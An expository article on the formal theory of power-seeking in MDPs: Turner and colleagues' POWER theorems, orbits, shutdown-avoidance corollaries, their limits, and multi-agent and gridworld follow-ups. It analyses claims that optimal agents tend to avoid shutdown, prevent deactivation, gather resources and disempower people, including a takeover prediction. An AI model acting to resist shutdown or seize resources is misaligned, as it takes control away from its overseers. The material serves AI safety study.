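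Ties can make up a large part of an orbit, because many reward functions make Left and Right equally good. An agent rewarded equally in every state has no reason to prefer Right to Left. Its reward function satisfies the definition but gives the agent no incentive to seek power.

The comparisons also hold only in pairs. The first two rows show that most reward functions rank Right at least as high as Left, and that most rank Left at least as high as Shutdown, but only 7 of the 15 do both. Four rank Shutdown above Left, five rank Left above Right, and just one, which rewards Alcove and Shutdown, is in both groups, so eight violate at least one of the comparisons. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that the members of an orbit that agree with one comparison need not be the ones that agree with the other.

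In another respect, the claim is stronger than a statement about half of all reward functions, because it applies within every orbit. No set of rewards has reassignments that favour Left more often than Right. A statement about the whole space could be true even if many orbits favoured Left more often.

Each member of an orbit counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be much more likely to specify some members than others, and philosophers have since disputed whether equal counting can support predictions. The theorem itself states only that at least as many reassignments fall on one side as on the other, and this count involves no prediction.

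The old results for IID rewards follow as a special case. Reassigning rewards among states leaves an IID distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. "Most" then becomes an ordinary inequality in which the first option does at least as well as the second under that distribution, as in the earlier comparison of Right and Left under uniform rewards.

The guarantee covers only half of every orbit because the argument uses a single swap. If several swaps work, a reward function that favours s′ may have several partners that favour s, so a larger majority might favour s. Turner and colleagues left open whether an environment with a million usable swaps would guarantee stronger incentives than an environment with one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later raised the guarantee to three-quarters of every orbit, in an example where an agent that maximises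 average reward can avoid shutdown.

### Comparing the POWER of two states

Write F(s) for the set of all visit distributions that policies can produce from s, and F_nd(s) for the non-dominated ones. Proposition 6.6 applies the pairing argument to POWER:

If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

If a state s offers a relabelled copy of every future worth choosing at another state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over reward functions. The result for values extends to POWER because POWER is an average over reward functions, and an inequality that holds for each reward function also holds for the average. POWER leaves out the reward of the state itself, but the comparison still holds. Every future from s′ begins in s′ and its copy begins in s, so φ must swap the two states and their rewards.

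The class here contains all distributions whose rewards lie within fixed limits, which ensures that the average in the definition of POWER exists. Any single reward function qualifies because these MDPs have finitely many states.

The requirement to copy F_nd(s′) rules out cases where s has more options but lacks something s′ offers. For example, a state that leads to a thousand rooms after a delay doesn't contain a copy of a state that leads to one room immediately. The proposition requires copies only of non-dominated futures, so s need not match dominated ones, such as going back and forth between Right and Porch.

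The copy must also come from a single involution that works at every discount rate. The same swap must handle both staying in Left and going back and forth.

In the proposition's strict version, if F_nd(s) includes at least one visit distribution outside the copy of F_nd(s′), then the reverse claim, POWER(s′, γ) ≥most POWER(s, γ), is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Right meets this condition because of the future in which the agent settles in Porch, which is the unique best choice when only Porch has a reward. The strict version means that s leads in at least one orbit, but not necessarily in all of them, since the orbit with one rewarded state is still evenly split. To find an orbit where s leads, the proof uses IID rewards from a continuous, bounded distribution, under which s has strictly more POWER.

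The extremes of γ have to be excluded because extra options can become worthless there. As the earlier table showed, Right loses its advantage over Left as γ approaches 0. At the other extreme, where the agent is completely patient, suppose that s leads to a terminal room either directly or through a passage, and s′ leads directly to a different terminal room. The passage gives s an extra future, which is best for less patient agents when the passage has a high reward, but it makes no difference to this agent.

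### Comparing two actions

Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to the agent's actions. Let a and a′ be two actions at s, and let F_a be the set of visit distributions from s under policies that take a whenever the agent is in s. Define F_a′ in the same way. Suppose F_a contains a copy of F_a′. The proposition then has two parts, each with a further condition.

1. If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then the average POWER of the states that a leads to is ≥most the average POWER of the states that a′ leads to, for every γ from 0 to 1 and for bounded distributions.
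2. If the agent at s can reach the states that lie beyond a or a′ only by taking a or a′ there, then the optimality probability of a is ≥most that of a′, for every γ from 0 to 1 and for any distribution at all.

At Fork, let a be moving to Right and a′ be moving to Left. The swap copies both futures on the left to the right and leaves Fork in place. The agent never returns to Fork, and neither side is accessible from the other or from Shutdown. Both parts therefore apply, so within every orbit, going right is optimal at least as often as going left and leads to more POWER at least as often. In the orbit of 15 at γ = 0.9, only going right is optimal for six reward functions and only going left for five. For the other four, either both are optimal or neither is.

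The condition in part 1 concerns choices that the agent can undo. If a′ took the agent into a cupboard and it could step back out to s, it could then take a instead. F_a′ leaves this out because its policies take a′ at every visit to s. If the agent can't return to s, F_a′ covers everything the agent can do after a′, and the comparison of POWER is sound.

Part 2 is about optimality, so a must beat every other action at s, including a′. In the numerical example, going left is optimal under R because its value of 8.95 is higher than Shutdown's 8.5 and going right's 5.6. Going right is then optimal under φR because its value of 9.8 is also higher than Shutdown's 8.5. The swap doesn't change Shutdown's value because Shutdown leads to none of the states whose rewards are swapped. The condition guarantees the same for every action at s other than a and a′.

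A hall with three doors shows what can go wrong without this condition. The first door opens onto a terminal room X, the second onto a terminal room Y, and the third onto a passage W that leads to Y. The first two doors have the same structure, so swapping X and Y makes each a copy of the other. But the third door also leads to Y, which breaks the condition.

With uniform IID rewards, the second door is optimal only if Y has the highest reward of the three, which has probability 1/3. If W has a higher reward than Y, the third door is better than the second because it replaces the agent's first step in Y with a step in W. The first door is optimal when X has the highest reward, and also in many cases where W does, since the agent passes through W only once. The probability that the first door is optimal is 1/3 + γ/6, or about 0.48 at γ = 0.9. The orbit of an IID reward distribution has only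 one member, and under that member the first door is more likely to be optimal than the second, even though the two lead to equally good rooms.

The condition allows duplicate actions. If two actions at s lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the paper treats them as equivalent, and either can replace the other.

The strict version requires a visit distribution that is available through a, lies outside the copy of F_a′, and is non-dominated among all those available from s. If one exists, the reverse inequality fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, in part 1 or part 2 depending on which condition holds. This requirement excludes extra options that would never be the unique best choice. At Fork, moving to Right and then settling in Porch satisfies it.

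Turner and colleagues also prove a version in which a and a′ don't have to be available in the starting state. The agent starts in one state and chooses between the two actions in another. This version also requires that the agent can reach the states beyond that choice only by taking a or a′, and that the involution leaves every other state in place.

### Why the symmetries are hard to satisfy

Both propositions cover every discount rate, which makes their conditions demanding. A visit distribution depends on when the agent reaches each state as well as which states it reaches, because later visits count for less. The visits in its copy must therefore happen at the same times. At Start, a robot that moves to Off is in its terminal state after one step, but one that moves to Corridor needs two steps to reach Kitchen or Lab. No relabelling makes the two-step path match the one-step path at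 every γ, so Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to this choice.

The conclusion also fails for some sets of rewards. Let the five states have the rewards 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1,000 in some order, and let γ = 0.5. By the condition given earlier, Corridor is optimal when the average of its own reward and the better of Kitchen's and Lab's is at least Off's reward. The rewards are spaced so widely that if either reward in the average is lower than Off's, the average is too. Corridor is therefore optimal only if its own reward and the better of Kitchen's and Lab's are both higher than Off's.

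Whether Corridor is optimal depends on how the rewards of Off, Corridor, Kitchen and Lab rank. Off has the lowest of the four in a quarter of the assignments, and Corridor is then optimal. Off has the second lowest in another quarter, and Corridor is then optimal only if the lowest belongs to Kitchen or Lab, which the robot can avoid. That is true in two-thirds of these cases, or 1/6 of all assignments. In the remaining half, Corridor is never optimal. Corridor is therefore optimal in 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 of the assignments, or 50 of the 120 members of the orbit, and Off is optimal for the other 70. With uniform IID rewards at the same discount rate, Corridor is optimal with probability 0.58, but that result doesn't extend to every orbit.

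Adding an entrance hall between Start and Off restores the symmetry, because shutting down then also takes two steps. Swapping the hall with Corridor, and Off with Kitchen, now maps the only future on the shutdown side to a future through Corridor, which also leads to Lab. Corridor is therefore optimal at least as often as the route to Off, in every orbit and at every discount rate.

Exact copies are even harder to find when moves can fail at random. Suppose that in the left-right environment a move between Left and Alcove fails one time in ten, leaving the agent where it is, and a move between Right and Porch fails one time in nine. The expected numbers of visits no longer match under any relabelling, and adding more rooms on the right with the same failure rate wouldn't help. Going right might still be the better choice for a large majority of reward functions, but the propositions can't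 establish it. Turner and colleagues left the study of environments that are only "almost similar" for future work.

The condition on other routes can also easily fail in ordinary settings. One example in the paper is a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase is irreversible and strictly reduces the robot's options, and Turner and colleagues write that Proposition 6.9 "suggests" that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. "Suggests" is the right word because part 2 no longer applies if the robot can also walk away and come back to break the vase later, since a third action then leads to the states with a broken vase. Reward functions that ignore the vase also give the robot no reason to protect it.

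Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries required at every discount rate as "hard-to-satisfy". Much of the difficulty comes from having to match journeys step by step. For an agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward, the extra step through Corridor doesn't matter, and swapping Off and Kitchen is enough.

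## Long-run behaviour and shutdown in the 2021 theorems

Turner and colleagues proved a second group of theorems for agents that maximise average reward per time step. These theorems require a match only between the places where an agent can end up, regardless of how long it takes to get there.

The widely spaced rewards, for which the earlier comparison failed, show the difference. At γ = 0.5, Corridor was optimal in only 50 of the 120 assignments. An agent that maximises average reward enters Corridor whenever Kitchen or Lab has a higher reward than Off, which is true in 80 of the 120.

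### Recurrent state distributions

A recurrent state distribution is the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. It comes from the policy's visit distribution f, with each entry multiplied by 1 − γ:

d(x) = the limit of (1 − γ) f(x) as γ approaches 1

For the robot that goes to Kitchen, f is 1 for Start, γ for Corridor and γ²/(1 − γ) for Kitchen. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives shares of 1 − γ, γ(1 − γ) and γ². As γ approaches 1, these tend to 0, 0 and 1, because the robot spends all its time in Kitchen in the long run. An agent that leaves Fork and goes back and forth between Left and Alcove has shares of γ/(1 + γ) and γ²/(1 + γ) in those two states, which both tend to 1/2.

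The shares add up to 1. The policy's average reward is the sum of each state's share times its reward. If a faulty lift takes the robot to Kitchen seven times in ten and to Lab otherwise, and the robot stays where it arrives, its distribution is 0.7 for Kitchen and 0.3 for Lab.

Six recurrent state distributions are available from Fork. The last column of the table gives the probability that each has the highest average reward when rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1.

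| Long-run behaviour from Fork | Share of time | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Left | Left 1 | 0.200 |
| Alternate between Left and Alcove | Left 1/2, Alcove 1/2 | 0.094 |
| Stay in Shutdown | Shutdown 1 | 0.235 |
| Stay in Right | Right 1 | 0.235 |
| Stay in Porch | Porch 1 | 0.235 |
| Alternate between Right and Porch | Right 1/2, Porch 1/2 | 0 |

The first two probabilities come from comparing the best average on the left with the rewards of Shutdown, Right and Porch. A number m between 0 and 1 exceeds three independent uniform draws with probability m³. Half the time, Left has a higher reward than Alcove and the best average on the left is the larger of two uniform draws, whose cube averages 2/5. The other half of the time, the best average is the midpoint of the two draws, whose cube averages 3/16. Halving these averages gives 0.2 and 0.094. Shutdown, Right and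 Porch share the remaining probability equally.

Alternating between Right and Porch is dominated, as before, but alternating between Left and Alcove isn't, because the agent can't stay in Alcove.

A policy is average-optimal if it leads to the best available recurrent state distribution from every state. This standard is lenient because rewards collected along the way don't affect the long-run average. If Corridor has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the robot enters Corridor at any discount rate below 1. But all three of its futures have an average reward of 0, so moving straight to Off is also average-optimal.

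### Comparing sets of end points

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, both available from a state s. It has two conditions:

1. D contains a copy of D′, so that some involution turns D′ into part or all of D.
2. No state with a positive share in D or D′ also has a positive share in a non-dominated distribution outside both sets.

Under these conditions, for every distribution over reward functions, the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up in D is ≥most the corresponding probability for D′, where "most" refers to orbits as before. If D also has a non-dominated member outside the copy of D′, the reverse inequality fails.

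The proof uses the pairing argument again. The second condition allows the swap to move only the states that D and D′ use, so all the competing end points and their rewards stay the same. A reward function that makes D′ best therefore has a partner that makes D best.

At Fork, let D′ be the two distributions on the left and D the three on the right. Swapping Left with Right and Alcove with Porch turns D′ into a copy of itself within D. Shutdown, the only other end point, shares no states with either side. Average-optimal policies therefore end up on the right at least as often as on the left in every orbit. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the probability of ending up on the right is 0.47, compared with 0.29 for the left.

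The second condition rules out some comparisons, such as staying in Left versus staying in Shutdown. Swapping the two states turns each option into the other, but the condition fails because alternating between Left and Alcove also uses the state Left. A high reward in Alcove makes alternating better than staying in Left, and Shutdown has no such alternative. If the theorem applied, the two options would have equal probability under IID rewards, but the table gives 0.2 for Left and 0.235 for Shutdown.

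Ignoring the timing of visits also removes some of the problems caused by random failures. Suppose again that moves between Left and Alcove fail one time in ten and moves between Right and Porch fail one time in nine. An agent that keeps trying to alternate still spends half its time in each of its two rooms on either side, so the copy still exists. If only the moves back from Alcove and Porch can fail, at the same rates, the copy no longer exists, because the shares of time are 9/19 and 10/19 on the left but 8/17 and 9/17 on the right, and no relabelling makes them equal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can still make the theorem hard to apply.

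They expect the conditions to hold in many of the environments researchers use, because these tend to be regular. For instance, if a robot can reach any of three similar rooms, its end points divide into three matching sets. An average-optimal robot then ends up in one of the first two rooms at least as often as in the third.

The same reasoning changes the conclusion about the robot in a room with a vase. Suppose the robot can move around in the same ways whether or not the vase is broken. Then its end points with the vase intact and its end points with the vase broken are copies of each other, so under IID rewards each set contains the best end point with probability 1/2. Breaking the vase early removes options, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the vase to survive in the long run.

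### From end points to shutdown

Turner and colleagues call a state a 1-cycle if the agent can choose to stay in it. A terminal state is a 1-cycle that the agent can't leave. By Corollary 6.14, if the agent can reach a 1-cycle x and at least one other 1-cycle with certainty, then the probability that some end point other than staying in x is average-optimal is ≥most the probability that staying in x is average-optimal. If it can reach a third 1-cycle with certainty, the reverse ≥most relation does not hold.

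The corollary follows from the theorem when D′ contains only staying in x and D contains every other end point. Swapping x with x′ gives the copy of D′ in D. No distributions remain outside the two sets, so the second condition holds automatically.

The argument about shutdown then takes three more steps:

1. Shutdown is a single terminal state, and the agent can also reach other 1-cycles.
2. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than shutdown.
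3. An agent that enters a terminal state never leaves it, so an agent that ends up elsewhere never entered shutdown.

Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. The third step holds when every move has a certain outcome. When outcomes are random, "somewhere other than shutdown" can include a chance of shutdown. If a staircase leads to Lab half the time and breaks the robot the other half, leaving it in Off, taking the stairs still counts as a different end point from certain shutdown. The corollary therefore covers policies with a high risk of shutdown as well as those that avoid it entirely.

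The paper illustrates the argument with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The model keeps the game's rules but drops its score, and a reward function can give any number to any state. In the position shown, a ghost kills the player at once if he goes left, and the game enters a terminal "game over" state, the only end point in that direction. Going the other way leaves thousands of end points within reach, so here the corollary does settle which action is favoured, and average-optimal policies tend not to go left.

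Whether the player also tends to avoid later deaths depends on how one models the end of the game. In the paper, the "game over" state shows the final configuration, so different deaths can lead to different terminal states. The result is then only that the player tends to avoid dying immediately, and he may well die later in a configuration with a higher reward. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* instead assumes one generic "game over" screen. Every death then leads to the same terminal state, so the corollary implies that the player tends to avoid dying at any time.

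The argument about shutdown depends on the same choice. The forum post's claim is conditional on a single terminal state representing "hard shutdown". If a modeller gave the robot three distinguishable off states and only two others, Kitchen and Lab, Theorem 6.13 would imply that optimal policies tend to shut down. Critics have since raised this objection.

The corollary is also weaker than some summaries of it. Turner (2022) wrote in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that "the vast majority of objective functions" favour plans that avoid shutdown. The corollary alone shows only that avoiding shutdown does at least as well as shutting down in every orbit. Establishing a large majority requires more, such as IID rewards and many end points, or the later theorem that raised the guarantee to three-quarters in one example.

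In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues inferred that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. In the model, an agent physically can if some policy prevents the deactivation and reaches other end points. Whether a real system has such a policy depends on its environment, which the corollary takes as given.

### Routes, stops and discount rates

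A result about end points doesn't usually determine the first action. The forum post gives the example of someone who must travel as quickly as possible to a random point on Earth. Most people would start by driving to the nearest airport, but someone with a private jet at home would not, since they can reach the same destinations by a different route.

The inference to actions works at what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to disjoint sets of end points. If the first action's set contains a copy of the second's, the first action tends to be average-optimal over the second and to lead to more POWER. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

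The corollary also allows agents to pass through 1-cycles. A robot can idle in the middle of a room, which makes that spot a 1-cycle. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay there forever, but they may cross it many times. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* summarises the point as a tendency to avoid 1-cycles, which it describes as states that lead only to themselves. That description fits only terminal states, which an agent can never leave once it enters, whereas it can leave other 1-cycles.

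The results are also proved only for γ = 1. POWER is continuous at γ = 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER than another there also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues had no similar result linking average optimality to optimality at discount rates just below 1, and they left it for future work.

The robot example shows why it is difficult to link average reward to discounting. With the rewards 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1,000, all 80 assignments that favour Corridor on average reward also favour it under discounting once γ is above 0.999. If the rewards are instead 0, −1, −1,000, −1,000,000 and −1,000,000,000, Corridor is optimal in only 50 assignments even at γ = 0.99, because one step in a very bad Corridor can outweigh a long stay in a good room. Rewards spaced widely enough have the same effect for any γ below 1. How close γ must be to 1 therefore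 depends on the orbit, and no single value works for all orbits.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gave a result for discount rates γ below 1, in a different setting. The result starts with a reward function for which shutdown is optimal and redirects it towards a state that the agent can keep revisiting. Shutdown is no longer optimal after this change if γ is above a threshold that depends on the state.

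Complete patience also causes a problem when machines can wear out. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down at every step, wherever it is, and a broken robot stays in Off. Every policy then ends in Off with probability 1, so every policy is average-optimal. The corollary no longer applies, because the robot can't stay for ever in any other 1-cycle. A robot with γ = 0.99, however, would behave almost exactly as if the risk didn't exist.

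### When seeking POWER is a detour

When an agent chooses between actions, the one that leads to more end points tends both to be optimal and to increase POWER, which measures how well an agent can do. An appendix to the 2021 paper shows that this link between optimality and POWER is not true by definition, using an environment in which one action leads to more POWER but is optimal less often.

A house with three floors, Top, Middle and Bottom, gives the same values. An agent at the Gate can enter at Top or Middle. At each step after that, it can only stay on its floor or go down one.

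From Top, a completely patient agent can settle on the best of three floors, so with uniform IID rewards Top has POWER 3/4. From Middle, it can settle on the better of two, so Middle has POWER 2/3. Entering at Top is therefore more POWER-seeking than entering at Middle.

The optimal entrance depends on which floor has the highest reward. If it is Top, the agent enters at Top and stays there. If it is Middle or Bottom, the agent enters at Middle, because entering at Top would spend a step on a floor with lower reward.

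| Entrance | POWER, γ = 1 | Probability of being optimal, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Middle | 2/3 | 2/3 |

These optimality probabilities are the limits, as γ approaches 1, of the probabilities for discounting agents, so the wasted step still affects them. The step does not change average reward, however, so entering at Top is average-optimal for every reward function.

The reversal occurs at every discount rate γ above 0, not only under complete patience. Top has more POWER than Middle, but entering at Top is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/6, which is below 1/2.

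The two measures rank the options differently because POWER depends on how much an option is worth, while optimality probability depends on how often it is best. Top has the highest reward one time in three, and starting there then raises the agent's long-run average reward by a mean of 1/4. This accounts for the whole difference of 1/12 in POWER. In the other two-thirds of cases, starting at Middle is better by a single step's reward, which doesn't affect the long-run average but does decide which action is optimal. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

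The disagreement remains when we count over orbits. Every floor reachable from Middle is also reachable from Top, so Top has at least as much POWER for every distribution. But entering at Top isn't more likely to be optimal for most distributions in the paper's sense, because the uniform IID distribution is the only member of its orbit, and under it entering at Middle is optimal with probability 2/3 and entering at Top with probability 1/3.

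The forum post describes another way the measures can diverge, which depends on the shape of the reward distribution. In its example, high rewards are more common than low ones, and most agents take a path that leaves them no further choices, even though the alternative would leave them a choice. The alternative involves a weighted average of several rewards, so it is less likely to give an exceptionally good result than a path that depends on a single reward.

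Such cases can exist because POWER and optimality probability have separate definitions. Whether the two agree depends on the environment, so a theorem that connects them needs conditions on it. The house fails the condition for a fork in the road because its two entrances share Middle and Bottom. If the entrances led to separate floors, three from Top and two from Middle, a completely patient agent would enter at Top with probability 3/5.

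## Resources, other agents and the kinds of goal assumed

In the house with three floors, entering at Top gave the agent more POWER but was usually a detour. Gathering resources could be a detour too, since an agent with more money can do more, but earning it takes time. The 2021 theorems don't settle whether optimal policies tend to gather resources, because they are about options and shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that, if γ is near 1, an agent that acts optimally will tend to gather resources to gain power, which will leave other agents in the same environment worse off. They said they did not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

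In his thesis, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also expected agents with misspecified objectives to take resources from people, because resources are limited. The thesis's power-seeking theorems describe a single agent in an environment, so this competition is inferred from them rather than proved.

### What a proof would need

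A proof would first need to define a resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote resources into their model, but an MDP has only states and transitions. One could pick out a feature of the state, such as a bank balance, and call it a resource if having more of it adds to the agent's options without removing any. Proposition 6.6 would then imply that states with more of the resource tend to have more POWER, provided that their futures contain a copy of the futures of states with less.

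Showing that getting rich is optimal would be harder. Earning money delays the futures it leads to, and the theorems that cover every discount rate require copies that can be reached without that delay. The theorems about average reward ignore delay, but under them an agent can waste a thousand steps and still count as optimal. The conjecture is about agents with γ slightly below 1, which neither group of theorems covers in general.

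The claim about other agents needs a further argument. An MDP represents other agents only as part of the transition probabilities and includes no measure of what they can achieve. A proof would have to define one and show that it falls as the first agent's resources grow. It may not fall. For example, a miner who digs up ore that nobody else could reach gains resources without taking any from others.

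In August 2021, Turner wrote in a forum post that the theorems don't directly prove that gaining money or social influence is convergently instrumental. He expected that such resources would eventually be explained in terms of formal power.

### An illustration with money

The environment below is invented and small enough to solve completely. From Start, one action leads to the terminal state D. The other leads to Job, where the agent spends one step earning money. From Job it can move to A, B or C, which are also terminal. Rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1.

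Leaving out the reward of Start, going to D is worth γr(D)/(1 − γ). If m is the largest of r(A), r(B) and r(C), earning is worth γr(Job) + γ²m/(1 − γ). Multiplying both values by (1 − γ)/γ shows that earning is optimal exactly when

(1 − γ) r(Job) + γm ≥ r(D).

As with Corridor, the probability is the average of the left side. The average of r(Job) is 1/2 and the average of m is 3/4, so earning is optimal with probability (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which simplifies to 1/2 + γ/4.

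If money buys a choice among n things, the average of m is n/(n + 1), and the probability becomes 1/2 + γ(n − 1)/(2(n + 1)).

| Things money can buy | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

If money buys only one thing, the agent has no reason to prefer earning it. At γ = 0.9, the probability that earning is optimal can't rise above 0.95 however much money buys, because D's reward is sometimes so high that a low-reward step at Job isn't worth taking. The tendency weakens when jobs are longer. If earning takes k steps and money buys three things, the probability is 1/2 + γᵏ/4, which is only 0.59 for ten steps at γ = 0.9. The tendency can also reverse when Job's reward is low. If that reward is always 0, the probability for three things is 3γ/4,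 which is below one half when γ is less than 2/3.

The conjecture is about accumulating resources, so it matters whether an agent that already has some money should earn more. Suppose a very patient agent can already buy any of n things, and can work one more step before choosing. It should stop working only if something it can already buy has the highest reward at stake, counting the reward of the extra step itself. If the extra step adds one new thing, there are n + 2 rewards at stake, and working on is optimal with probability 2/(n + 2). This is 0.4 for an agent that can buy three things and 0.02 for one that can buy 98. If the extra step instead doubles the number of things, the probability is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is always more than one half. Whether agents tend to keep accumulating resources therefore depends on how quickly extra resources add new options.

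The example leaves out most of what makes money a resource. The calculation would be the same if Job were an empty passage, and with only two things to buy, it would be the same as the robot's choice between Corridor and Off. The agent has no balance to add to or spend. Nobody pays its wages or competes for the job, and nobody else wants A, B or C. The agent also can't buy D with the money, although in practice money seldom rules out what one could have had without it. The example therefore supports the claim that options are useful, but no claim about taking them from others.

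### POWER in games

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (March 2021), which Jacob Stavrianos and Turner wrote as midco and TurnTrout, was the first attempt to extend POWER to several agents. It used Bayesian games, in which each player has a private "type" that determines their goal. The players draw their types from a known joint distribution and then act simultaneously. Each player's reward depends on their own type and on everyone's actions.

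A player's POWER in such a game depends on how the others play. Turner had first thought of defining it as what a player can enforce against everyone else's best efforts. He and Stavrianos instead held the other players' strategies fixed:

POWER(i, σ) = E[the largest expected reward that player i can get by choosing an action, given the others' strategies in σ],

where σ lists everyone's strategies and E averages over player i's possible types.

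Their theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. The players' POWER then adds up to at least c, and it equals c exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. This is because a player's best reply earns at least as much as the strategy they actually use, so the players' total POWER is at least as high as their total earnings, which are c. The two totals are equal only if every player is already playing a best reply.

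A coin game illustrates the theorem. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so c = 1.

| How they play | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First tosses a fair coin, second always shows heads | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Both toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

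When both players always show heads, each could guarantee a win, the first by continuing to show heads and the second by switching to tails. If the first player tosses the coin instead, the second can no longer guarantee a win by predicting the first's move. The first player's POWER doesn't change, because it depends only on how the second plays.

Stavrianos and Turner took the result as a sign that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. In the comments on the post, Adam Shimi said he had at first thought the theorem only formalised something obvious, that better play by one side in a constant-sum game leaves less for the other. He became somewhat more interested once he saw that the definition holds the other players' strategies fixed. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER is higher the worse everyone plays, which is odd for a measure of power. Turner replied that the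 result reflects a real phenomenon, because better play leaves fewer mistakes to exploit.

The theorem assumes a constant-sum game, in which the players' interests conflict completely, so it doesn't show that agents with different goals will come into conflict. It also covers only a single round of simultaneous moves, so no player can build up resources. A related conjecture is that in games more generally, one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's. The follow-up post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* treats constant-sum games and common-payoff games, in which all players have the same incentives, as opposite extremes. It suggests that some general relationship between alignment and the scarcity of POWER connects the two, but it doesn't establish one.

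### Computing POWER for one and two agents

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and his colleagues calculated POWER numerically in gridworlds, where at each step an agent stays in its square cell or moves to a neighbouring one. They sampled many reward functions, drawing each state's reward independently from the same uniform distribution. They then computed the optimal policy for each function and averaged the results to estimate each state's POWER. They later released their software as POWERplay.

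The first experiment placed one agent on a three-by-three grid. The centre had more POWER than the corners. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, POWER can be calculated exactly from the number of cells it can occupy next. That number is three from a corner, four from an edge cell and five from the centre, which gives POWER values of 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6.

In a larger maze, the positions with the most POWER depended on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.01, dead ends had the least POWER, corridors had more, and junctions had the most. At γ = 0.99, POWER was highest near the middle of the maze, at a junction no more than seven steps from any other cell. Another junction offered as many immediate moves but was at least ten steps from the far corner, and it had less POWER. On an irregular grid of 220 cells, the highest POWER also shifted from positions with many immediate moves to central ones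 as γ increased.

Harris suggested that if far-sighted agents find POWER concentrated in a few places, they might compete for them, although he drew no firm conclusion from experiments with one agent. But the colours on his maps show only relative differences, because they run from the lowest POWER in each picture to the highest. Turner and colleagues had proved that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of two states differs by at most 1 − γ if an agent can move from either one to the other in one step. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by at most 0.01. As γ approaches 1, the differences vanish and the POWER of every cell in the small grid approaches 9/10. A patient agent gains little from holding a central position that it can reach whenever it likes, so places worth competing for would have to be hard to reach or easy to lose.

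The two-agent experiments placed Agent H, which stood for a human, and Agent A, which stood for a powerful AI, on the same grid. Each state consisted of both agents' positions, which gives 81 states on the small grid. In the main experiments, the agents had independent goals, so their rewards were uncorrelated, but their POWER was negatively correlated across states. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Agent A's POWER depended little on where Agent H was. The same pattern appeared in a bigger maze, even though the agents could share a cell and could not block each other.

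The team called this "misalignment by default" and described it as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. Although H and A have unrelated goals and can't block each other, each loses from the other's freedom because its reward depends on both agents' positions.

A smaller example, also illustrative, shows the same effect. H picks one of two rooms, and then A either picks one of two other rooms or is stuck in one of them. H's rewards for the four possible pairs of positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. H knows whether A can move and how their goals are related. The table gives the average result for each agent.

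| A's goal | H's result, A stuck | H's result, A free | A's result, A stuck | A's result, A free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as H's | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated to H's | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Opposite to H's | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

When A is stuck, H chooses the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. When A is free and has an unrelated goal, H can't tell which room A will pick, so it does best by choosing the room with the better average of two rewards, and it gets 37/60 on average, or about 0.62. A's freedom therefore lowers H's average reward by about 0.05 and raises A's by about 0.17, so the total rises. With opposite goals, H loses as much as A gains, as in a constant-sum game, and with identical goals both agents benefit.

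If H cared only about its own room, its average would be 2/3 in every row, whether A was free or not. So the negative correlation between agents with unrelated goals depends on what those goals are assumed to be about. People do care about some of what others do, but IID rewards over joint positions make H care about A's location as much as its own. Harris and his colleagues also made A dominant by design. They considered the setting a useful model of the limiting case in which an AI far outclasses people, but not of the period before that.

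Computer chess provides an example with opposed goals. Researchers had programs play each other while scoring positions with random numbers unrelated to winning. Programs that searched more moves ahead consistently beat those that searched fewer. The deeper programs tended to choose moves that gave their own pieces more mobility, which is a resource in chess. More available moves meant more random numbers to choose from, and the highest of many random numbers is usually higher than the highest of a few.

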